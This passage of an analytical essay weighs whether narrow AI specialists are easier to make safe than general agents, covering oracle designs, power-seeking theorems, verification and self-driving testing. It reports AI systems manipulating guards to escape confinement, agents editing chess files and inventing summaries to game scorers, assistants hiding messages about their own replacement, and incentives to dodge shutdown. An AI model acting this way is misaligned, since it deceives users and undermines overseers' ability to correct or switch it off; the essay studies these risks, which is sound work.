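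### The safety case for systems that only answer

Most answers can't be formally proved, so the case for question answerers needs other arguments. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously favor oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two main reasons for this preference.

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, may be easier to make safe than an AI that acts. Physical confinement is simple and well understood, and a system with no machinery to control can't build anything. A safe oracle is also easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an AI that acts to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately.

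The main worry is that a confined system can affect the world by manipulating the people who read its answers. The companion paper describes experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the person guarding it to let it out in three of five attempts. Five games with a human playing the AI are weak evidence about machines, but they show that a guard who knows the danger may still give in. A capable system could also hide a flaw in a useful design, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. *Dreams of Friendliness* makes the same objection, that a powerful system without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

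Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to design oracles that would be safe even in the worst case. They assumed that the system would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release.

Their *counterfactual oracle* develops the remedy of withholding some forecasts at random. Its reward is

*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is its answer, *F* is the true value and *S* is a proper score. *I* is 1 if a random draw has hidden the answer from everybody, and 0 if people will read it. When people will read the answer, the system shuts down with no reward before they see it, so escaping gains it nothing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why this works. An ordinary question answerer has both a reason to influence the world and the means to do so. The counterfactual oracle has a reason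 only when nobody reads its answer, and then it lacks the means.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network of this kind to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Once investors read a prediction, the company's profit became 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been, plus 0.6 times the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, because publishing it would have raised the profit to 10.5.

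The design also works only for questions that a program can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to carry out the treatment in the hidden cases and record the result before the answer can be scored.

Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which leaves little room for persuasion. But people can easily undermine such limits. If they consider messages of up to five bits safe but need to choose among 1,024 options, which takes ten bits, they may ask two oracles for half the answer each. Unless they can check each half separately, the two oracles could together deliver a dangerous message.

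### What a domain limit adds

To manipulate someone, a system needs knowledge of people and enough room in its answers to use it. Restricting the system to one domain can remove either. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another page of McCarthy's essay, points out that MYCIN had no knowledge of the doctor it was advising, so it couldn't plan for what the doctor would do with its advice. McCarthy was describing a limitation, but it is an advantage for safety. A narrow domain also makes it easier to list the permitted answers in advance, such as the antibiotics a hospital stocks.

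MAI-DxO has only part of this protection. Its designers could limit its output to the names of tests and diseases, but the underlying model has learned a lot about people.

Sarma and Hay warn that a fault in a specialist may be harmless when people use the specialist on its own, but a more general system that relies on it could exploit the fault to deceive its user. Restricting a system to one domain also doesn't prevent people from using its correct answers to cause harm.

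### Whether a safe theorem prover would be useful

Arbital's *Oracle* raises a different objection. People might be able to build a system that safely tells them whether a theorem has a proof, but Arbital's contributors couldn't see how to use it to save the world. In the safest version, the system passes its proof to a checker, which outputs a single bit for "valid" or "not valid", and nobody reads the proof. But AI safety researchers seldom have a finished statement that only needs proving, since most of their work is finding out what to state. If they let the system suggest statements, they lose the safety of the single-bit output, because the system can then influence the design of future AI.

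The AI proofs of 2026 make theorem proving look far more valuable than it did when Arbital's contributors wrote. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October, the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

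That construction would have been lost if the only output had been one bit. Much of the value of these proofs comes from reading them, which requires a wider output channel than the safest design allows. About 10,000 AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so it isn't evidence that a sealed specialist could have found it.

The objection is weaker for software. Programmers often need to prove a specific statement, such as that a program never leaks a password. Sarma and Hay note that theorem provers already verify critical software and hardware. More secure software would help contain dangerous AI, though it wouldn't be enough to "save the world". Arbital's contributors were right about the single-bit machine, but they underestimated a prover whose proofs people can read and use.

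### Questions outside the domain

Nobody can ask a theorem prover about cooking, so it never needs to refuse such a question. An answerer built on a general language model has to recognise questions outside its domain and decline them. Developers usually instruct it to do this, but they can also train it to. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared several methods on three families of models. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the examples of irrelevant requests were varied. When the examples were less varied, *circuit breakers*, which disrupt the network's internal processing of unwanted requests, did quite well.

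Another approach, *activation steering*, makes refusal more likely by changing the numbers passing through the network while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies it to models that handle images, aiming to make them refuse irrelevant questions without refusing too many relevant ones.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well instructions alone work. They gave each model 21 roles, such as a bank's helper or a medical scheduler, with written rules about what to answer. Then they asked relevant questions, plain off-topic questions from an academic test, and the same off-topic questions disguised to look relevant. A disguised question might present a physics problem as something a customer needs to solve before making a payment. These are some of the results in English:

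| Model | Relevant questions accepted, percent | Plain off-topic questions refused, percent | Disguised questions refused, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

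The best models of 2025 did well, and newer ones may do better, but a refusal rate of 95 percent offers limited protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each disguised question independently had a 5 percent chance of being answered, someone who asked 20 would get at least one answer about 64 percent of the time. One success can also make the next easier. As a personnel assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions, but only 53 percent after it had answered a disguised one.

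Reminding the model after each question to focus on its original instructions raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent, with almost no increase in refusals of relevant ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, refuse 43 percent of relevant questions, up from 3 percent.

The alternative is to train a model that never learns anything else. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, did this with Mini-Enedina, a language model of only 37.5 million parameters that analyses how beams bend. They report that all its outputs have a valid structure, which doesn't show that the numbers are right. The model has no knowledge of poetry or politics for a disguised question to reach. But a model doesn't automatically recognise when it can't answer a question, and Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge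 that developers have to build in the ability to abstain.

Topic filters don't stop questions that belong to the domain but exceed the system's knowledge. A question about MYCIN's cholera patient would pass any filter for medical questions. To catch such cases, the system has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and decline to answer if the estimate is too low. MAI-DxO's panel, for example, commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold. This rule protects patients only if the system's stated certainty matches how often it is right.

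## Specialists that act

Since a wish granter acts before anybody has looked at its output, any protection has to come from the way its builders made it.

### Four parts of an acting system

An acting system receives *observations* before each decision and chooses among its *actions*. Its developers train it to increase a *reward*, a number that measures success. It may also have a *model of the world*, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of an action. Developers can restrict each of these four parts separately.

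AlphaZero's chess player is narrow in its input, output, reward and model of the world. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its network, which takes as input the last eight positions, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible and two move counters. The network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 ways of moving a piece, plus an estimate of the game's result. The reward is the game's actual result. The model of the world is the rules of chess, which a search program uses to try out lines of play.

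A controller for a fusion experiment has similar limits, but it runs a machine that can break. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas too hot to be allowed to touch the walls. The plasma can slip out of place within milliseconds, so the controller has to keep adjusting the currents in the magnet coils. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, trained small networks to do this for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Each network reads magnetic sensors and coil currents, and sends commands to 18 coils 4,000 times a second. At each training step, its reward was 1 if the plasma had exactly the target shape, and fell towards 0 as the shape moved away from the target.

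The running network turns readings directly into commands without consulting a model of the world. The only model was the plasma simulator in which Subbotin and colleagues trained it. On the real machine, their later controllers usually kept the plasma's edge within an average of about 1.2 centimetres of the target. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report similar success on a Chinese machine. Their network held the plasma's height to within a few millimetres, about as well as the standard controller, while driving the coils less hard.

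The table compares these systems with a language model that someone has told to win a chess game and connected to a computer.

| Part | AlphaZero's chess player | Plasma controller | Language model told to win at chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Positions and a few facts about the game | Magnetic readings and coil currents | Any text, including the computer's files |
| Actions | Chess moves | Commands to 18 coils | Any command the computer accepts |
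| Reward | The game's result | Closeness to a target shape | Success at many kinds of task in training |
| Model of the world | The rules of chess | None when running, a plasma simulator in training | Much of what people have written about |

Designers can enforce limits on a system's actions more reliably than limits on the consequences. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a system from DeepMind and Google that ran the cooling at two real sites and cut energy use by about 9 percent at one and 13 percent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this system faced two kinds of constraint. Designers can guarantee that it never issues a forbidden command, but not that a sensor will stay within its limits an hour later, because the system can only predict the sensor's reading. Similarly, in one tokamak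 run with more heating than the controller's reference case, every command stayed within its permitted range, but the plasma's edge moved much closer to the wall.

### Resources and survival inside the domain

AlphaZero's network learned only from games against itself, yet its evaluations came to favor having more pieces. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's estimate of a game's result from quantities human players use. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important later.

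These are correlations, but there is good reason to expect them. Extra pieces usually give a player more moves to choose from, and the best move in a large set is at least as good as the best in any part of it. But extra pieces can hurt, since a single knight can checkmate a king hemmed in by its own pieces. A strong program will also give up its queen to force checkmate, because material is useful to it only as a means of winning.

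Many writers on AI risk expect something similar in the world at large. They argue that nearly any goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, a thesis known as *instrumental convergence*. In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless people designed it very carefully (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off.

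This doesn't apply to AlphaZero's chess player. It estimates only the result of the current game, so the prospect of playing later games doesn't affect its estimate. If the operator switches the computer off and enters the same position a week later, the network receives the same numbers and gives the same output. The search can't plan to resist being switched off, because it examines only chess positions, which don't include the operator or the switch.

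*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes this objection to Omohundro and adds that more computing power wouldn't help a chess program step outside the game. Progress in chess programs fits that view. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than the version before it, partly because its network receives new information about pairs of pawns. Stockfish 19 also shuts itself down when it receives an invalid position. The instruction to do so is in the code around the search, so shutting down is never an option that the search compares with winning.

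The post calls it impossible "by definition" for a chess program to leave its search space. That is true only if the program chooses its moves by searching chess positions, which people have to confirm by examining how it works. The post accepts that a system with a wider search space, such as a military drone that has learned chess, might find the strategies Omohundro feared. Omohundro had that sort of system in mind, a machine with the same goal as the chess program but able to act in the world, rewrite its own software and foresee the effects.

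The plasma controller comes closer to protecting its own survival. During training, the simulator ended a run whenever the plasma strayed more than 16 centimetres from its target. Rewards were never negative, so ending a run early meant losing all the later rewards, and the network learned to prevent early endings.

An operator's switch would cut off the rewards too. In training, each step lasted a millisecond, and a reward one step later counted 0.9 times as much. If the plasma always has the right shape, and the operator switches the controller off with probability *q* at each step, the expected total is

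1 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*)).

This is 10 if *q* is zero and about 9.2 if *q* is 0.01. A higher risk of being switched off therefore lowers the total, but no command to the coils can change *q*, so training can't reward the network for lowering it. The planning horizon is also very short. If an operator needs 200 milliseconds to react, rewards that far ahead count for less than a billionth of their value.

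A system with no model of its operators could still learn to avoid their interventions if they took part in its training. Suppose a cooling system learns in a real building, where staff override it whenever the lobby sensor reads above 25 °C. If each override reduces its reward, it may learn to chill the lobby and neglect the other rooms. It would need no concept of staff, just as the bank predictor needed no concept of a panic. Training in a simulator without staff rules this out. Training on records from a real building is less safe, because the records may include past overrides.

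### What the power-seeking theorem assumes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. Its model has finite sets of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent is optimal, meaning that no other way of choosing actions would get it more reward.

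One example is a small map. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right or a shutdown state that it can never leave. The left room has one place where the agent can stay forever, and the right room has two. If the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, it will usually go to the best of the four places to stay, including shutdown.

If any four different rewards are shuffled among those places, the highest falls on shutdown in a quarter of the shuffles, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other three-quarters. Turner and colleagues proved a weaker bound of one half, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised it to three-quarters. The effect is stronger in larger worlds. In Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

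Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*. E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the higher of two rewards.

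The theorem applies only to the states in the set. For a chess player facing a fixed opponent, the states are positions, and the player can never leave a position where the game is over. For most ways of assigning rewards to positions, an optimal player would therefore tend to keep the game going and its options open, which is instrumental convergence within the game. The set has no state in which the computer is unplugged, so the theorem doesn't imply that the player would avoid being unplugged.

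Even within the game, what holds for most reward functions may not hold for the one the developers chose. For example, a program rewarded for winning will end the game at once if it can give checkmate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises this problem for the theorem in general. It argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act if those values were shuffled is weak evidence of what it will do.

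Thorstad also shows how much depends on the way people divide the world into states. One example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between being in Dreamland and being switched off, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

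Thorstad's third objection is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that one leads to the other. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of the thesis, proving that power is useful for most final goals, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Chess has a rough parallel, since winning a queen for nothing is almost always good, while trading a bishop for a knight depends on the position.

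### The same task given to a general agent

A language model told to win at chess has a task as narrow as AlphaZero's, but its observations, actions and knowledge remain broad. In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how such agents behave by telling language models to win against Stockfish and letting them operate the computer that held the game. The models could therefore change the game's files, although doing so is not part of chess.

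According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, altered the game's state or other files in a substantial share of trials without being prompted to. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Models without this training, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried similar methods only after a hint that normal play would fail.

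Omohundro anticipated the problem in his talk. A chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its record of wins can change the number without playing chess. AlphaZero's player has no move that edits a file, so it can't do this, but the language model can edit files and has learned from its training what a file is and what editing one would achieve.

The experiment shows that a general agent may look for ways to succeed outside the activity people intended. It doesn't show a model gathering power or resisting its operators. The test is also contrived, because the model has little chance of beating a far stronger chess opponent by playing honestly.

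Malmqvist later found similar behaviour at tic-tac-toe in 2025. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

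Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. To look for a cause, the researchers compared four pairs of models before and after *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. Explicit instructions not to exploit a particular flaw reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

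These results weaken one of Thorstad's replies to worries about AI. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models understand what people mean, and so are less likely than simple systems to cause terrible harm by pursuing a badly worded goal. That may well be true of terrible harm, but a model can understand that its user wants a real summary and still invent one, so understanding an instruction is not enough to keep it within the intended task.

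### Restricting the task or the agent

People can narrow an acting system by restricting the task to a small goal, or by restricting what the agent observes, knows and can do. The Palisade experiment restricted only the task. AlphaZero's chess player has both restrictions, and the limits on the agent explain why it doesn't alter the computer's files.

The task-directed system described on Arbital carries out limited orders one at a time and relies mostly on restricting the task. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an order to paint all cars pink. The difficulty is getting the system to paint the cars without also turning everything else it can reach pink.

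Setting a small goal doesn't solve this. Suppose a system is told to paint one car and is 99 percent sure it has succeeded. It could become 99.9 percent sure by installing cameras, and surer still by guarding the car against anyone who might repaint it. Arbital therefore lists further requirements. *Mild optimisation* means the system stops trying once the result is good enough. *Low impact* means it does the job with as few side effects as possible. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) try to define low impact in general terms, so even a very powerful AI would leave most of the world alone.

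A system that meets all these requirements still isn't a specialist, because someone could order it to paint a car today and cure a disease tomorrow. Low impact seems to require broad knowledge, since a system can't limit side effects that it can't foresee. The plasma controller can't take side effects into account, so it is safe only to the extent that its 18 commands can't cause serious ones.

One of Arbital's variants, the *behaviourist genie*, does restrict the agent. It may know enough about matter to invent new technology, but its makers forbid it to model human minds in any detail. It is a generalist that lacks the knowledge of people it would need to manipulate them.

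In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, doubted that a task-directed system could work without understanding people. He thought that carrying out instructions harmlessly already requires predicting well what the user would object to. Yudkowsky replied that a system could make a burrito with few side effects, and ask people about any large ones, without predicting everything they value. This reply is more convincing for tasks like making a burrito than for jobs that consist of dealing with people.

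### Domains that include people

A trading program has narrow observations, such as prices and other traders' orders, and it can only buy and sell. Its reward is profit. But it has to model how other traders will react, because a large purchase pushes the price up. A program that learns this can profit from moving prices as well as from predicting them. Unlike a captured queen in chess, the money it makes is also useful outside its domain, because the program's owner can spend it on anything.

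Avoiding shutdown can be part of the domain too. Suppose a firm switches its program off once recorded losses exceed $100, and counts a loss only when the program sells. The program holds shares that are $110 down. If it waits, they are equally likely to recover to a loss of $90 or to sink to a loss of $140, and it will then sell. If it stays on afterwards, it expects to earn another $20. The expected results are

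selling now: −110
waiting: ½ × (−90 + 20) + ½ × (−140) = −105.

The program does better by waiting. Without the switch-off rule, it would earn the extra $20 in every case. Selling would then give −90 and waiting −95, so it would sell. The rule therefore leads it to take a gamble it would otherwise avoid. It needs only a model of the rule, not a representation of the operator as a person.

The firm can remove this incentive by counting losses at the current market price, so that the rule triggers whether or not the program has sold. But the program may be able to raise that price with a small purchase, which would shrink the recorded loss and keep the program running. The rule is reliable only if it depends on something the program's orders can't affect.

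This qualifies the explanation for why the chess player ignores its operator. A small domain protects people only if the system cannot model and influence its operator or the conditions for switching it off. Chess and plasma control meet that requirement. Trading may not, and driving may not either, because a self-driving car has to predict what people on the road will do.

How much a negotiating program needs to model people depends heavily on the form of the negotiation. A program that sells used cars by naming prices needs only a very simple model of people, an estimate of how likely a buyer is to accept each price. If buyers' limits are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, a price of *p* dollars earns *p* × (1 − *p*/10,000) on average, which is highest at $5,000. A program that negotiates in ordinary language needs to understand much more, so its builders will probably start from a general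 language model.

In several of their settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave language models jobs of this kind. As customer service agents, the models had to send every customer a rating link, but could improve their ratings by not sending it to angry customers. As sales assistants, they could reach a quota by recording invalid sales. The sales setting was among the three with the most gaming.

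In another setting, an email assistant decided which messages its user should read, and one message suggested replacing it with a better assistant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared how often each model hid this message with how often it hid one about replacing a different assistant, to separate self-serving choices from ordinary filtering. Although the task was only to sort email, the model received news of its own replacement and could suppress it. A program that negotiated only by exchanging prices would never receive such a message, but it also couldn't agree on a delivery date.

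## Whether specialists are easier to assess

Many people expect a specialist to be easier to assess than a generalist. Their argument has three premises:

- People can write down what counts as correct behaviour in the domain.
- Tests can cover the domain.
- A system that passes the tests will do as well in use.

All three hold for some specialists, but each fails for others that are just as narrow.

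### Writing down correct behaviour

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, comes close to the ideal. It can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

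*Reluplex* (2017) describes a program that Guy Katz and colleagues used to prove statements about these networks. One statement is that if another aircraft is between 250 and 400 feet away and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The statement also gives an exact range for each of the other four inputs. The proof covers every value in those ranges, while ordinary tests could try only some of them.

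Each network has 300 units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total *z*, then outputs max(0, *z*), so it passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with only two units shows how a proof works. Suppose its output is

max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*),

and somebody wants to prove that this never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1. If *x* is positive, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the second unit outputs −*x* and the first outputs 0, so the sum is again at most 1. If *x* is 0, so is the sum. A few cases settle the question for infinitely many inputs.

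A network of 300 units, each either passing on its total or not, can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to such proofs. Reluplex avoids much of it by delaying the split into cases. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits the problem only when it has to. As a result, it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

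Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, six of them on only one network each. Most held, but the program ran out of time on one and found inputs that violated two others. In one violation, the other aircraft was at a very different height and the previous advice had been a weak left turn. The network should have repeated or cancelled that advice, but for some inputs it did neither. A counterexample like this is nearly as useful as a proof, because engineers can correct the fault before anybody flies with it.

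Researchers have since applied verification tools to much larger networks. A 2022 competition for these tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to decide whether small changes to a given picture could change its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

Size is only part of the difficulty, because correct behaviour can also be hard to define. Katz and colleagues could state how the network should behave because every input to ACAS Xu is a physical quantity with a plain meaning. A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays is just as narrow, but nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixel brightness, so its developers train it on labelled examples. A verifier can prove that slightly brightening a certain X-ray won't change the diagnosis, but not that the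 diagnosis is right.

Driving falls between the two, because traffic law is written down but the rules a car follows can conflict. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, designed its cars to stop for school buses with flashing red lights and not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. Both rules were sensible, but the software sometimes gave priority to the wrong one. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes how some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they might be in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

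A generalist is even harder to specify. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that developers of general-purpose models have no specification to verify them against, because there is no single task. A radiologist can at least say whether an X-ray diagnosis was correct, and a later test may confirm it. So the premise favours specialists, but whether anyone can write a standard precise enough for proof depends more on the domain's inputs than on its breadth.

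### How many tests are enough

Where nobody can prove that a system is correct, people have to estimate how often it fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials to make that chance at most 0.05:

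(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

If a system does a thousand unrelated tasks and has to meet the same standard on each, testers need about 99,000 trials per task, or 99 million in total, to be 95 percent confident about all the tasks at once. Testing each task separately at 95 percent confidence would take only 30 million trials, but a system that falls just short of the standard would have a one in twenty chance of passing each test by luck, so with a thousand tests some lucky passes are likely.

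The strongest argument that specialists are easier to test is that they have fewer tasks to cover, but its force depends on what people want to know. If they only care about the overall failure rate, 30,000 trials drawn at random from real use are enough for any system, however broad. Spread over a thousand tasks, though, that is 30 trials per task, and 30 trials without a failure only show that a task's failure rate is below about 10 percent. A generalist could fail every time at one rarely requested task and still have an excellent overall record. That record would mislead a user who needs the task, and it would become out of date as soon as people started to use the system differently.

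The calculation also assumes that:

- the system stays the same throughout,
- the trials resemble real use,
- somebody notices every failure.

Specialists often break these assumptions too.

### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars limit testing by declaring an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. It can specify road types, speeds, weather, time of day and location. This restricts the car within a single domain, since it leaves out most of what people call driving.

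Even so, showing that such a car rarely kills anybody takes an enormous amount of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule gives

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

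Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million needed. But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. Waymo was not to blame, but the crash counts here because human death rates also include crashes that were the other driver's fault. With one fatal crash, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

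Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
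| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be two or three times higher than the recorded one, but it would still be far below the human rate.

Waymo describes several limits of the comparison. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and they aren't adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. These points don't undermine the finding that Waymo's cars have had fewer serious crashes in these places, but they limit how far it extends.

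The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where some of Waymo's most serious recent problems happened. In June 2026, the company recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California banned the company's cars from all the state's freeways starting 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

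Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other was for a problem with closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem by the end of the month.

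Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses are ordinary parts of driving, but a car encounters them much less often than traffic lights, so 271 million miles include far less practice with each of them. One domain therefore resembles the thousand tasks above, because an excellent overall record can hide a much higher failure rate in one kind of situation.

The school bus fault also shows how quickly test evidence can go out of date. Waymo's cars already had the rule about not holding up buses, but they began driving past stopped school buses only after an August 2025 software release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. The company's monitoring later traced the first known case to 22 September, and every car had a corrected version by 17 November. The miles that earlier versions had driven without this fault were no evidence about the new version.

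It is unclear how well the correction worked. Waymo believed the correction made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had already documented 19 incidents when the regulator wrote to Waymo about them on 24 November (Topka's email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)). A year later, the regulator opened a review of whether the correction was adequate. It told Reuters that most of the incidents had happened after November 2025 (*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Both sides could be right, since a car can break a rule less often than people do and still break it regularly.

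A bounded domain did make it easier to restrict the system after it failed. When Waymo's cars failed on freeways, the company took them off freeways everywhere and kept them driving on other streets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. A car's route planner can follow such a rule almost perfectly because a map shows which roads are freeways. A company that wanted its chatbot to stop discussing one subject would find it much harder to define what counts as that subject.

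### Go programs with a blind spot

Go has exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times. If assessment required only a clear standard and plenty of tests, Go programs would be among the best understood AI systems. KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download, was much better than any human player by every ordinary measure.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to that copy's evaluation of each position. This took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

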